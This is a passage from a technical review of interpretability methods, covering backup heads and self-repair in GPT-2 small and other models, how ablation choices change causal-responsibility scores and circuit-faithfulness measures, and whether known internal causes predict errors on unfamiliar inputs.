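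|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Freezing the backups increased the loss in all six Pythia models, so backups protect the output at every size tested. The smallest model recovered fully, but mainly because suppression eased, which isn't preemption. The largest model recovered only about a third of the contribution removed. If this trend continues, total effects will be less misleading in larger models, at least for this task.

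The link between primary and backup may also be less direct than the one from A1 to A2. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to the selected backup heads but left it in place for every other component. The backup heads barely responded, so whatever normally suppresses them seems to reach them partly through other components.

### Which question each verdict answers

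*Conditional Co-Ablation* also reports ablating the eight backups while leaving the name movers intact, which reduced performance by 0.30. We can therefore compare the three views of responsibility on GPT-2 small as well as on the preempting network.

| Measure | A1 | A2 | Name movers | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Effect with all later components frozen | 1 | 0 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
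| Average over backgrounds (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The total effect assigns no credit to A1 or A2, and it gives the name movers and their backups small, almost equal scores. It measures what would happen if we removed a component and let the rest of the network respond. Anyone who wants to shrink a model, or to stop a behaviour by disabling the heads that produce it, needs this information. Here it shows that disabling the name movers isn't enough to stop the behaviour. But the name movers' score of 0.28 doesn't measure how much they did in the intact run.

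Averaging each group's effect with the other group intact and with it ablated assigns responsibility to both groups. Ablating the name movers lowers performance by 0.28 when the backups are intact. Ablating all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.00 more than ablating the backups alone, so the average effect of the name movers is 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.66 for the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* cites a method of this kind called Neuron Shapley.

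This average measures how much the model's ability depends on a component when we don't know which others will be working. By that standard the backups deserve their credit, since the model could lose the name movers and still complete the sentence. But the average poorly describes what happened in this run, because it ranks the backups slightly above the name movers, which contributed more than four times as much to the answer.

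Freezing the later components gives A1 all the credit and A2 none, which identifies the component that produced the output. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible in the Hydra effect is the layer that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates after an ablation, and they suggested using Halpern's theory of actual causation to decide. Strobel and colleagues adopt Halpern's 2015 definition, partly because it avoids known problems with preemption. The definition favours the layer that acted, because the compensating layer's extra contribution exists only in the ablated run and so can't have helped to produce the original output.

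That seems the right answer about a particular output. A silent backup makes the output secure but doesn't help produce it, just as Billy's throw ensured that the bottle would break but didn't break it. Conditional co-ablation gives A2 a score of 1 because it instead measures what would take over if A1 failed.

Whether the name movers in GPT-2 small count as a cause also depends on which outcome we want to explain and which heads we freeze. With the name movers ablated and the documented backups frozen, the logit difference is still 2.29 − 0.57 = 1.72, so on average the model still prefers "Mary". The loss under this witness is 0.85 instead of 0.28, but that doesn't establish that the name movers are an actual cause of the preference for "Mary" over "John". Freezing every later component would leave a logit difference of only about 0.05, so on many prompts the preference would probably reverse.

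The same measure gives the backups 0.57 for what they wrote in the intact run and no credit for the 1.11 they would have added. The strength of the comparison with A2 therefore depends on what the backups normally do. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that seven of the ten heads they could test on this task were already active and opposing the signal before any ablation.

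## Whether backups switch on or were already active

When researchers ablate a component and a later one contributes more than before, the later one may have switched on, or it may already have been counteracting the first component and now have less to counteract. Only a component that switches on is a preempted backup, because preemption requires a backup that does nothing in the original run.

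Two small networks show how similar these cases can look. In one, A2 is a backup that makes up for 70% of any drop in A1, so A2 = 0.7 × (1 − A1) and y = A1 + A2. In the other, a component C cancels 70% of whatever A1 adds, and the rest of the network supplies a constant 0.7, so C = 0.7 × A1 and y = 0.7 + A1 − C.

| | Partial backup A2 | Opposing component C |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the original run | 0 | 0.7 |
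| Output with nothing ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Output with A1 ablated | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Output with only this component ablated | 1 | 1.7 |
| Output with both ablated | 0 | 0.7 |

Ablating A1 lowers the output to 0.7 in both networks and raises the later component's contribution by 0.7, from 0 to 0.7 for A2 and from −0.7 to 0 for C. A researcher who records only the size of that rise can't distinguish the two networks.

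Researchers already knew of components like C. Ahmad and colleagues cite McDougall and colleagues (2024) for the finding that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is predicting, which is called copy suppression. On the indirect-object task, the name movers raise the probability of the right name and this head lowers it, so the head has less to suppress when the name movers are removed. The anti-erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda described work in a similar way. McGrath and colleagues had treated compensation by other layers and suppression by late MLP layers as separate patterns, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general happens because ablation reduces opposition that was already there.

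### The dose scale

In their main experiment, the model reads a factual statement and answers whether it is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the claimed fact. The outcome is the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right answer minus the average for the wrong one, measured at the last position before the answer. The researchers tested instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 478 to 598 pairs per model, all of which the model judged correctly.

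In each model, one or two MLP neurons account for slightly more than half of the verdict margin. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they turn it down gradually. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. A dose of λ sets the activation to

m + λ × (a − a′)/2.

Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. A dose of +1 leaves it at 3, as in the clean run. A dose of 0 sets it to 2, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 sets it to 1, the partner's value, as an ordinary patch would. Doses below −1 exaggerate the wrong signal.

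The experiment then places one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to the chosen dose on the statement and let the rest of the model recompute.
2. Do the same on the partner, using the mirror-image value. At a dose of ½, the core is at 2.5 on the statement and 1.5 on the partner.
3. Pick a later component. In the statement's altered run, replace its activation with the one from the partner's altered run.
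4. Record how far the verdict margin falls. This fall is the component's contribution, E, at that dose. A positive E means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it.

Repeating this at several doses shows how the component responds as the core's signal fades and then reverses. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response is close to a straight line:

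E = own + γ × dose.

The term "own" is the component's contribution at dose 0, which comes from information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the component. A component with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight. The clean run has a dose of +1, so the component contributes own + γ in that run.

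### Results in four models

The later components were mostly single neurons, but some were output channels of attention heads or directions from a matrix decomposition. The researchers looked only at the weights and chose components that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Of the 81 later components that the core can influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

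Ahmad and colleagues say that these 68 components follow the law, but the test they had to pass checks only the slope, not whether the response is straight. Doses of +½ and −½, which the researchers ran after fitting the lines to +1, 0 and −1, give better evidence of straightness. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. However, interpolating between the two nearest measured points gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The response is smooth and a line summarizes it well, but other fits describe it more accurately. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits.

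The next table shows the counterweight that the researchers featured in each model. Contributions are averages over true and false statements.

| Neuron | Clean run (dose +1) | Signal removed (dose 0, fitted) | Signal reversed (dose −1) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23, neuron 8972 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Gemma, layer 38, neuron 7088 | −1.07 | −0.22 | +0.54 | −0.73 |
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −2.87 | −1.79 | −0.51 | −1.16 |
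| Mistral, layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.76 | −0.39 | +0.04 | −0.40 |

All four neurons push against the correct verdict in the clean run, and they do so less strongly when the core's signal is removed. At a dose of −1, the core pushes towards the wrong answer, and three of the neurons counteract it, which pushes towards the correct one. The models still answer correctly at this dose, and the Gemma neuron supplies 31% of the remaining margin on true statements. A component that hinders the correct answer in the clean run can therefore act as a backup when the run is altered enough.

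The Gemma neuron promotes "wrong", and its negative E scores imply a higher activation on true statements than on false ones. Its activation must therefore be positive on true statements or negative on false ones, and either would push against the right answer. The neuron could still be silent on one of the two prompts that E compares, but not on both.

The other counterweights are more varied. Adding own and γ for each of the 52 gives a negative clean contribution for about 40, a positive one for eight, and roughly zero for four. Three of those four have slopes of 0.002 or less, too small to matter. The fourth, neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral, has a slope of −0.093 and a clean contribution of about 0.002, as we would expect from an idle backup. However, that contribution is an average over both kinds of statement, so it could hide support on one kind and opposition on the other.

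A component's slope tends to be steeper when its input weights line up with what the core writes to the residual stream, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment doesn't predict whether the slope is positive or negative, and it correlates about as strongly with the size of the clean contribution. It supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation, but the connection from A1 to an idle A2 also exists before any ablation.

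Rescaling by the normalisation step explained very little of the change in contribution, at most 4.5% in an audit of one counterweight in each of three models. Rushing and Nanda attributed a larger share of self-repair to rescaling, but the results are compatible because they deleted components. Deleting a large vector usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping in the opposite signal, as the audit did, need not. For deletion, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the indirect-object backups kept about 81% of the growth in their ablation effects when the normalisation divisors were fixed at their clean values.

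### Ordinary ablations as uncontrolled doses

Any replacement value v for the core also corresponds to a dose:

λ = 2 × (v − m)/(a − a′).

Zero ablation of the neuron with activations 3 and 1 gives a dose of 2 × (0 − 2)/2 = −2, so it reverses the signal and doubles it. It would remove the signal, giving a dose of 0, only if the midpoint of the two activations were zero.

Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average when the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0. If the neuron's mean is 2.2, the pair above receives a dose of +0.2. A pair with activations of 2.1 and 1.9 receives 2 × (2.2 − 2)/0.2 = +2, so the ablation doubles the signal it was meant to remove. In the experiments, doses from mean ablation reached 5.1 in absolute value. Resample ablation inserts the value from a randomly chosen prompt, so its dose depends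 on chance. A prompt with the same answer gives a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing, while a prompt with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1.

The same problem affects the name movers in GPT-2 small. Mean ablation gives heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 a median dose of almost exactly 0, but the dose falls outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 6 and 8% for head 9. Such variation could explain some of the prompt-to-prompt noise that Rushing and Nanda found, although Ahmad and colleagues did not rerun those experiments.

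The dose scale also shows a limit of these ablations. Inserting the same value on a true statement and on its false partner can erase the difference between them but can't reverse it. The Gemma neuron's change from opposing the verdict to supporting it would therefore not appear under mean ablation, which would only weaken its opposition.

### Why a straight line doesn't rule out preemption

Ahmad and colleagues use the shape of the response to decide between the two explanations. If a component switches on, they expect it to stay at its resting value until the core's signal has fallen far enough, and then rise. The response of a component that was already responding to the signal should be a straight line.

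But the backup in the original preempting network also gives a straight line. With U = 1, A2 = max(0, U − A1) equals 1 − A1 as A1 falls from 1 to 0. If we treat A1 as the dose, own is 1 and γ is −1, so the backup counts as a counterweight even though it is idle when A1 = 1. The line would have a flat stretch only if U were less than 1. With U = ½, for example, A2 would stay at 0 until A1 had fallen by half.

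Averaging can also produce a straight line from components that switch on suddenly. The fitted law describes averages over hundreds of pairs. If a backup is always either fully on or fully off, and the doses at which it switches on for different prompts are spread evenly over the range, its average response is a straight line.

Partial redundancy also gives a negative slope. In the earlier example where the output levels off gradually, y = x − x²/4 and x = A1 + A2. With A2 fixed at 1, its contribution to the output is 3/4 − A1/2.

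| Arrangement | Contribution as A1 varies | Slope | Clean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle backup | 1 − A1 | −1 | 0 |
| Opposing component C | −0.7 × A1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Partly redundant component | 3/4 − A1/2 | −1/2 | +1/4 |

All three count as counterweights, so we can't tell them apart by the slope. We can instead use the contribution in the clean run, which is zero for the idle backup, negative for the opposing component and positive for the partly redundant one. By this test, the four neurons featured above are opposing components, and Ahmad and colleagues are right about them.

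### The indirect-object heads

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the circuit in which researchers first found backups. The core was heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, two of the three name movers. Ten other heads in the circuit come late enough to respond to them, and seven of these responded reliably and roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of a connection that was already active. All ten heads, rather than seven, qualify under a second way of choosing reference values.

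Head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppression head, has the steepest slope, at −0.89. It opposes the correct name in the intact model, so it fits their account well. The slopes of the other six heads range from −0.02 to −0.13.

The other copy-suppressing head, head 10 in layer 11, had a curved response. When the researchers added head 7 in layer 10 to the core and moved the three heads together, the response became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. Head 7 had been absorbing much of the change before it reached layer 11.

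But one of the seven counterweights is head 0 in layer 10, the third name mover, which supports the right name in an ordinary run. A negative slope means that a head does more for the answer when the other name movers do less, not that it opposes the answer.

Four of the eight documented backups are also among the seven, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the clean contributions that were missing for the backups as a group. Together they contribute 0.57 in the intact model, already a third of what they contribute without the name movers, although the paper calls them dormant. The paper also weakened the name movers in steps and measured how much further the logit difference fell, on average, when a single backup was ablated.

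| Share of the name movers' output removed | Further loss from ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The increase is almost perfectly linear, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, but on average these heads already help in the intact model, and they help about twice as much without the name movers. An idle backup would start at zero and an opposing component below it. If these heads were like C, ablating them after the name movers would do no further harm, because they would have nothing left to oppose. They are most like the partly redundant component, although their own outputs also change.

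This pattern fits another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss more speculatively. On this view, successive layers gradually improve a running guess. Later components would then be active in every run and do more when the guess they receive is worse.

Both kinds of response seem to occur on the same task, because released opponents such as the copy-suppression head probably account for part of the recovery from outside the documented backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that ranking heads by the rise in their direct contribution repeatedly puts the copy-suppression head in the top eight, alongside real helpers. The paper's own score would separate helpers from released opponents in the small networks, because ablating A2 matters more once A1 is gone (0.7² − 0² = +0.49), while ablating C matters less (0² − 0.7² = −0.49).

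The two papers disagree about at least one head, head 6 in layer 10. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed, but Ahmad and colleagues found that it hardly responds. The difference is probably due to the kind of ablation, the prompts, or the use of direct effects in one paper and total effects in the other. One paper also removed an extra name mover, but that can't explain the difference because the extra head is in the same layer as head 6 and so can't change its output.

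The weights don't settle the dispute either. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope correlates at 0.82 with how closely the name movers' output aligns with the weights that control where a head attends. The weights that determine what a head copies show no such relation. This is consistent with a standing connection, but also with the first head that copies the name sending a signal that reduces copying by later heads.

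### How each view treats an opposing component

Ablating C alone gives it a score of 1 − 1.7 = −0.7. The negative score is appropriate because the output occurred despite C. An idle backup scores 0, so counterfactual dependence distinguishes it from C as long as researchers keep the sign. A search that selects components by the absolute size of their effect would include C in the circuit.

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, if C is only allowed to be 0 or 0.7, it isn't a cause of y being at least 1, because switching C off raises y. If C is also allowed to be 1, y could fall to 0.7, and C becomes a cause of the output merely because it could have opposed the output more strongly. Researchers who want to avoid this have to allow only alternative values at which C opposes the output less than it actually did.

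C's effect is also perfectly robust. If we set C and A1 separately, raising C from 0 to 0.7 lowers the output by 0.7 whatever the value of A1. A graded score should therefore report an effect's direction as well as its robustness.

The classification matters most for A1. In both networks, ablating A1 lowers the output by 0.3, or by 1 if the later component is frozen. For the partial backup, 1 is the right measure, because A2 did nothing in the original run and A1 produced the whole output. For the opposing component, freezing C at 0.7 preserves opposition that exists only because of A1. Halpern's bodyguard example has the same structure, since the antidote counts as a cause of survival only if we hold fixed the poison that it provoked. A1 wrote 1 to the output, but 0.7 of that cancelled the opposition it caused, so its net contribution was 0.3.

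The same reservation applies to the name movers' score of 2.52 with all later components frozen. The score correctly measures what they wrote, but some of that output offset suppression by the copy-suppression head, which acts more strongly because of them. Freezing only the heads that add support after the ablation, and letting the suppressors respond, would give a fairer estimate of the name movers' net contribution.

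### What one task leaves open

The evidence for opposing components comes mainly from one task, measured at one answer position. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to other tasks, particularly those where a model writes longer text. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects how they chose the components, and they warn against treating it as a general proportion. The untuned versions of all four models show the same kind of response, so instruction tuning didn't create it.

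They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that contributes almost nothing in the clean model and becomes active only after an ablation. Finding one would require measuring clean contributions on individual prompts, because preemption concerns a single run. A head with an average contribution of 0.07 might contribute a little on every prompt, or nothing on most prompts and a lot on a few. In the second case, it would be a preempted backup on the prompts where it contributes nothing.

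## How far the scores depend on the perturbation and the inputs

A head's contribution varies from prompt to prompt and depends on what a researcher changes and which value replaces the original activation. Researchers have to make these choices under every view of responsibility, and for a robustness score they also have to choose how to weight the backgrounds. If careful researchers choose differently and get different scores, a score may reflect their choices more than the network.

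### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and found that it preserved 87% of the logit difference between the two names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes of method:

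- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score.
- Inserting values from other prompts instead of averages lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every position in the text, instead of only where the circuit's definition called for it, also lowered it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with connections and specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two had used the same method.

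The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found a few single-prompt scores in the tens of thousands of percent. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced such extremes mostly to prompts where the full model's effect is close to zero, so that a small error becomes a huge percentage. Such extreme scores are therefore poor evidence that a circuit has failed.

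Other disagreements arise because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys that information, so under zero ablation the connection counts as part of the circuit. Inserting the value from another input doesn't, because positions are the same on every input, so under that test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer but searched with values from other inputs, and three search algorithms seemed to fail. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once the right answer and the search used the same kind of ablation.

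Both results about that connection are true. The network needs the positions, but it doesn't matter which input they come from. Larger models show a similar split. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports twelve circuits that each recovered at least 91% of the model's performance in a patching test. When the researchers set everything outside the circuits to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

### Samples, settings and templates

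Researchers usually average a component's effect over many prompts, so the score also depends on which prompts they choose. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching (EAP), it often exceeded the mean.

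They then searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 when they redrew the dataset at random from the same prompts, 0.790 when they generated new prompts, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. The last figure isn't quite comparable with the others, because they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

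Changing the search settings could make a larger difference. On the greater-than task in one of the Llama models, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections with only three in common (an index of 0.086). On the indirect-object task, circuits of six and nine connections had one in common. This instability isn't confined to circuits that explain the model poorly. The indirect-object circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 70% of prompts, but the greater-than circuits did so on only about 20%.

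Wu and colleagues argue that these differences have several causes and that better methods can remove some of them. A popular version of EAP multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and then stays at 1, where the gradient is 0. The activation has raised the output by 2, but its score is the change of 1 times the average gradient of 1, which is 1. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change at each step by the gradient at that step and add the products, which gives 2. In their tests, circuits found from different samples of 1000 prompts overlapped at least as much when they used this score as when they used the older one.

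Wording still affects the result when a better score is used. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. This is compatible with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, because they averaged over many prompts and used other tasks.

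Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together, taking every option from published software. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 of the 15,840 combinations produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement of its main layers and size, of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next (28%) placed it in the late layers.

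Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. In 18% of the pairs, one circuit has 10 connections and the other has 10,000, so their overlap can't exceed 0.1% even if the large circuit contains the small one. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the network. However, the 27% includes very large circuits, which involve so many components that they all lead to the same statement. Among circuits with 10 connections, the statements differed 45% of the time.

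The limit on circuit size and the choice of components also affect whether a behaviour looks localised. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) looked for circuits specific to a model's preference for one programming language's syntax. It found them in 1 of 15 cases with a limit of 12 components and in 6 of 15 with a limit of 40. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole heads and layers are consistent across a task's prompts, but removing them damages other tasks as much as their own. Removing circuits made of neurons mostly damages their own task, but these circuits share few neurons across prompts.

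### Stable estimates and stable causes

We can easily have a stable estimate (one that hardly changes when we collect new data) without a stable cause (one whose effect hardly changes when the background does), or the reverse.

Suppose we ablate A1 in the redundant network on 10,000 inputs, and A2 is on for half of them. The effect is 0 when A2 is on and 1 when it is off, so the average is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. Another 10,000 inputs would almost certainly give an average between 0.48 and 0.52, so the estimate is stable even though A1's effect disappears on half the inputs. Conversely, a noisy gradient method may give a component a different score each time, even if the component has exactly the same effect on every input.

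Averaging over more prompts gives a more precise estimate of a connection's mean effect, but the effect still varies just as much from prompt to prompt. If the standard deviation is half the mean, as Méloux and colleagues found for many connections, an average over 1000 prompts has a standard error of only about 1.6% of the mean, so variation between prompts doesn't by itself make the average unreliable. The circuits can still change from sample to sample, because gradient methods add noise and because a tiny difference in score can move a connection across the cutoff for inclusion.

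Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. This is a sensible check on the estimate, but a circuit could pass it even if half its connections mattered only for one sentence template and half only for another, as long as every dataset contained both templates in similar proportions. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a discovered circuit will remain stable when the dataset changes, but these also concern the estimate. To test whether the same connections matter for different inputs, researchers have to report effects separately for each template or background.

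### Activations that no input produces

An ablation can also put the network into a state it never reaches on ordinary inputs. Earlier work on the dose scale showed that an ordinary ablation can double or reverse a signal instead of removing it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a patch made entirely of natural values can create an unnatural combination. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first value from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and so outside the circle.

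They found similar departures from natural activations in real models with three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned direction between inputs. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

A departure can be harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 leaves the result the same. A harmful departure activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. They illustrate this with a small network that adds up three units and outputs class A if the sum is positive. Each class has two natural inputs, and the patch adds the average difference between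 the classes to a class B input.

| Input to the three units | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the class A inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

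The patch makes the network classify both class B inputs as class A, as the researcher hoped. But on the first input it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the patch had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A.

The same patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, which depends partly on unit 3 and partly on a separate context signal. After the patch on the first class B input, a signal above 0.75 makes the network choose C. Without the patch, the signal would have to exceed 1.25 according to their equations. An experiment in which the signal stayed below 0.75 would not reveal this effect.

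Their remedy adds a penalty while a method learns which direction to swap. The penalty grows with the distance between the altered activations and the average of natural activations that have the same values for the variables of interest. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. In an artificial task, a version of the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was at least 99.7% with or without it. Interventions that kept activations closer to natural ones also tended to work better on classes the method hadn't seen.

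The penalty reduces but doesn't remove the risk of activating a hidden pathway, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Averages can be unnatural too. In the last row of the table, the average of the two class A inputs has a sum of 0, so the network doesn't assign it to class A.

Self-repair after an ablation may come from a hidden pathway that never operates on ordinary text. In the preempting network, A2 acts only when U is on and A1 is off. If no real input produces that combination, A2 operates only when a researcher ablates A1. To show that a backup operates on ordinary text, researchers would have to find natural inputs on which the primary component fails and the backup takes over.

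Restricting experiments to natural states would be too strict, though, because it would rule out the witness that shows A1 is a cause. In slides on the same work, Grant and colleagues point out that the harm from an unnatural intervention depends on the claim. Such an intervention may be enough to show that a pathway can do something, but not that the network normally uses that pathway.

### What each side can reply

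Those who define responsibility by counterfactual dependence can reply that their scores disagree only because researchers leave out part of the claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend stating exactly what quantity a study estimates and what kind of intervention defines it. They interpret the usual result of a circuit search as the effect of one chosen ablation on the tested prompts, and this effect doesn't yet establish a unique location. A complete claim would name the prompt, the component, the replacement value, the components held fixed and the measure of the output. Any two researchers who tested that claim on the same network would get the same answer.

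This reply works for the connection that carries positions, since the two ablations test different contrasts. But it makes each claim very narrow. Stating a contrast precisely does not make it relevant, so someone who wants to know whether a head handles grammatical number still has to argue that the chosen contrast bears on that question.

Defenders of robustness can report how a score varies with the weights instead of choosing one set, which would look arbitrary. As the probability p that A2 is on goes from 0 to 1, A1's dependence score falls from 1 to 0 in the redundant network and rises from 0 to 1 in the conjunctive one. If the output is the sum of A1 and A2, ablating A1 always has the same effect, so its score is 1 whatever p is. The slope of the score against p is the interaction effect, which is −1 in the redundant network, +1 in the conjunctive one and 0 in the additive one.

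*CIRCUS* (2026) publishes a distribution over search settings rather than backgrounds. It runs a circuit search with many settings, counts how often each connection appears, and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. If two connections are redundant, the search may keep either one depending on its settings, so each might appear in about half the circuits. With ten interchangeable connections, each might appear in only a tenth and be classed as noise, even though each is sufficient for the output. Researchers who publish such frequencies should also test whether the connections that appear less often can replace one another.

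The first reply seems enough to make a score a fact about the network, because the weights determine the result of any fully specified intervention. The second is needed for claims about what a component generally does. Neither reply justifies a particular cutoff score for including a component in a circuit, so membership remains partly a matter of convention even when every score is exact.

### Predicting answers on unfamiliar inputs

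A score is more useful if it also predicts something that wasn't used to calculate it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether known causes inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct could predict when the model would answer correctly. Their main method was counterfactual simulation, which they applied to indirect objects.

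1. On familiar prompts, find the activations that carry a key variable, such as whether the right name is the first or second in the sentence.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and store those activations.
3. Insert them into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how often the patched runs give the answer that the variable should produce. If the model chose the first name on the new prompt, for example, it should now choose the first name in each familiar one.

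The average over familiar prompts is very close to the sufficiency score, the share of backgrounds in which a component's value produces the outcome. Huang and colleagues describe this average as a measure of how robust a causal relation is to changes in the background. Their second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable from the same activations and predicts an error when the classifier is unsure.

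They compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from activations at the last word of the prompt. The tasks covered indirect objects, price ranges, factual recall (RAVEL), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). They changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer but reduced the model's accuracy. The table gives the ROC-AUC (0.5 is chance) for one change in each task. The confidence column gives the best of four versions.

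| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last word | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
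| Following an instruction, greater length | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes tested. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, where confidence did better on the multiple-choice questions and the probe did better on price ranges.

Because the methods differ in more than their use of causes, a fairer test is to train the same kind of probe on different activations. With names in another language, a probe on the causal variable scored 0.806 and one on background activations scored 0.541. But with rephrased templates on the same task, the background probe scored higher, 0.749 against 0.665. Knowing the location of a cause therefore helps only in some cases, and much of the gain probably comes from the intervention itself.

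A large causal effect also didn't guarantee good predictions. Some activations in early layers had nearly perfect effects in patching tests but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables these activations represent, whether or not it answers correctly. A component can consistently affect the answer without being the part that fails when the model makes a mistake.

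*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Sun (2025) for the related finding that models which use consistent circuits across variants of an input generalise better to longer inputs and to new structures and combinations. This is evidence about how well the whole model generalises, not about whether one component's score was right.

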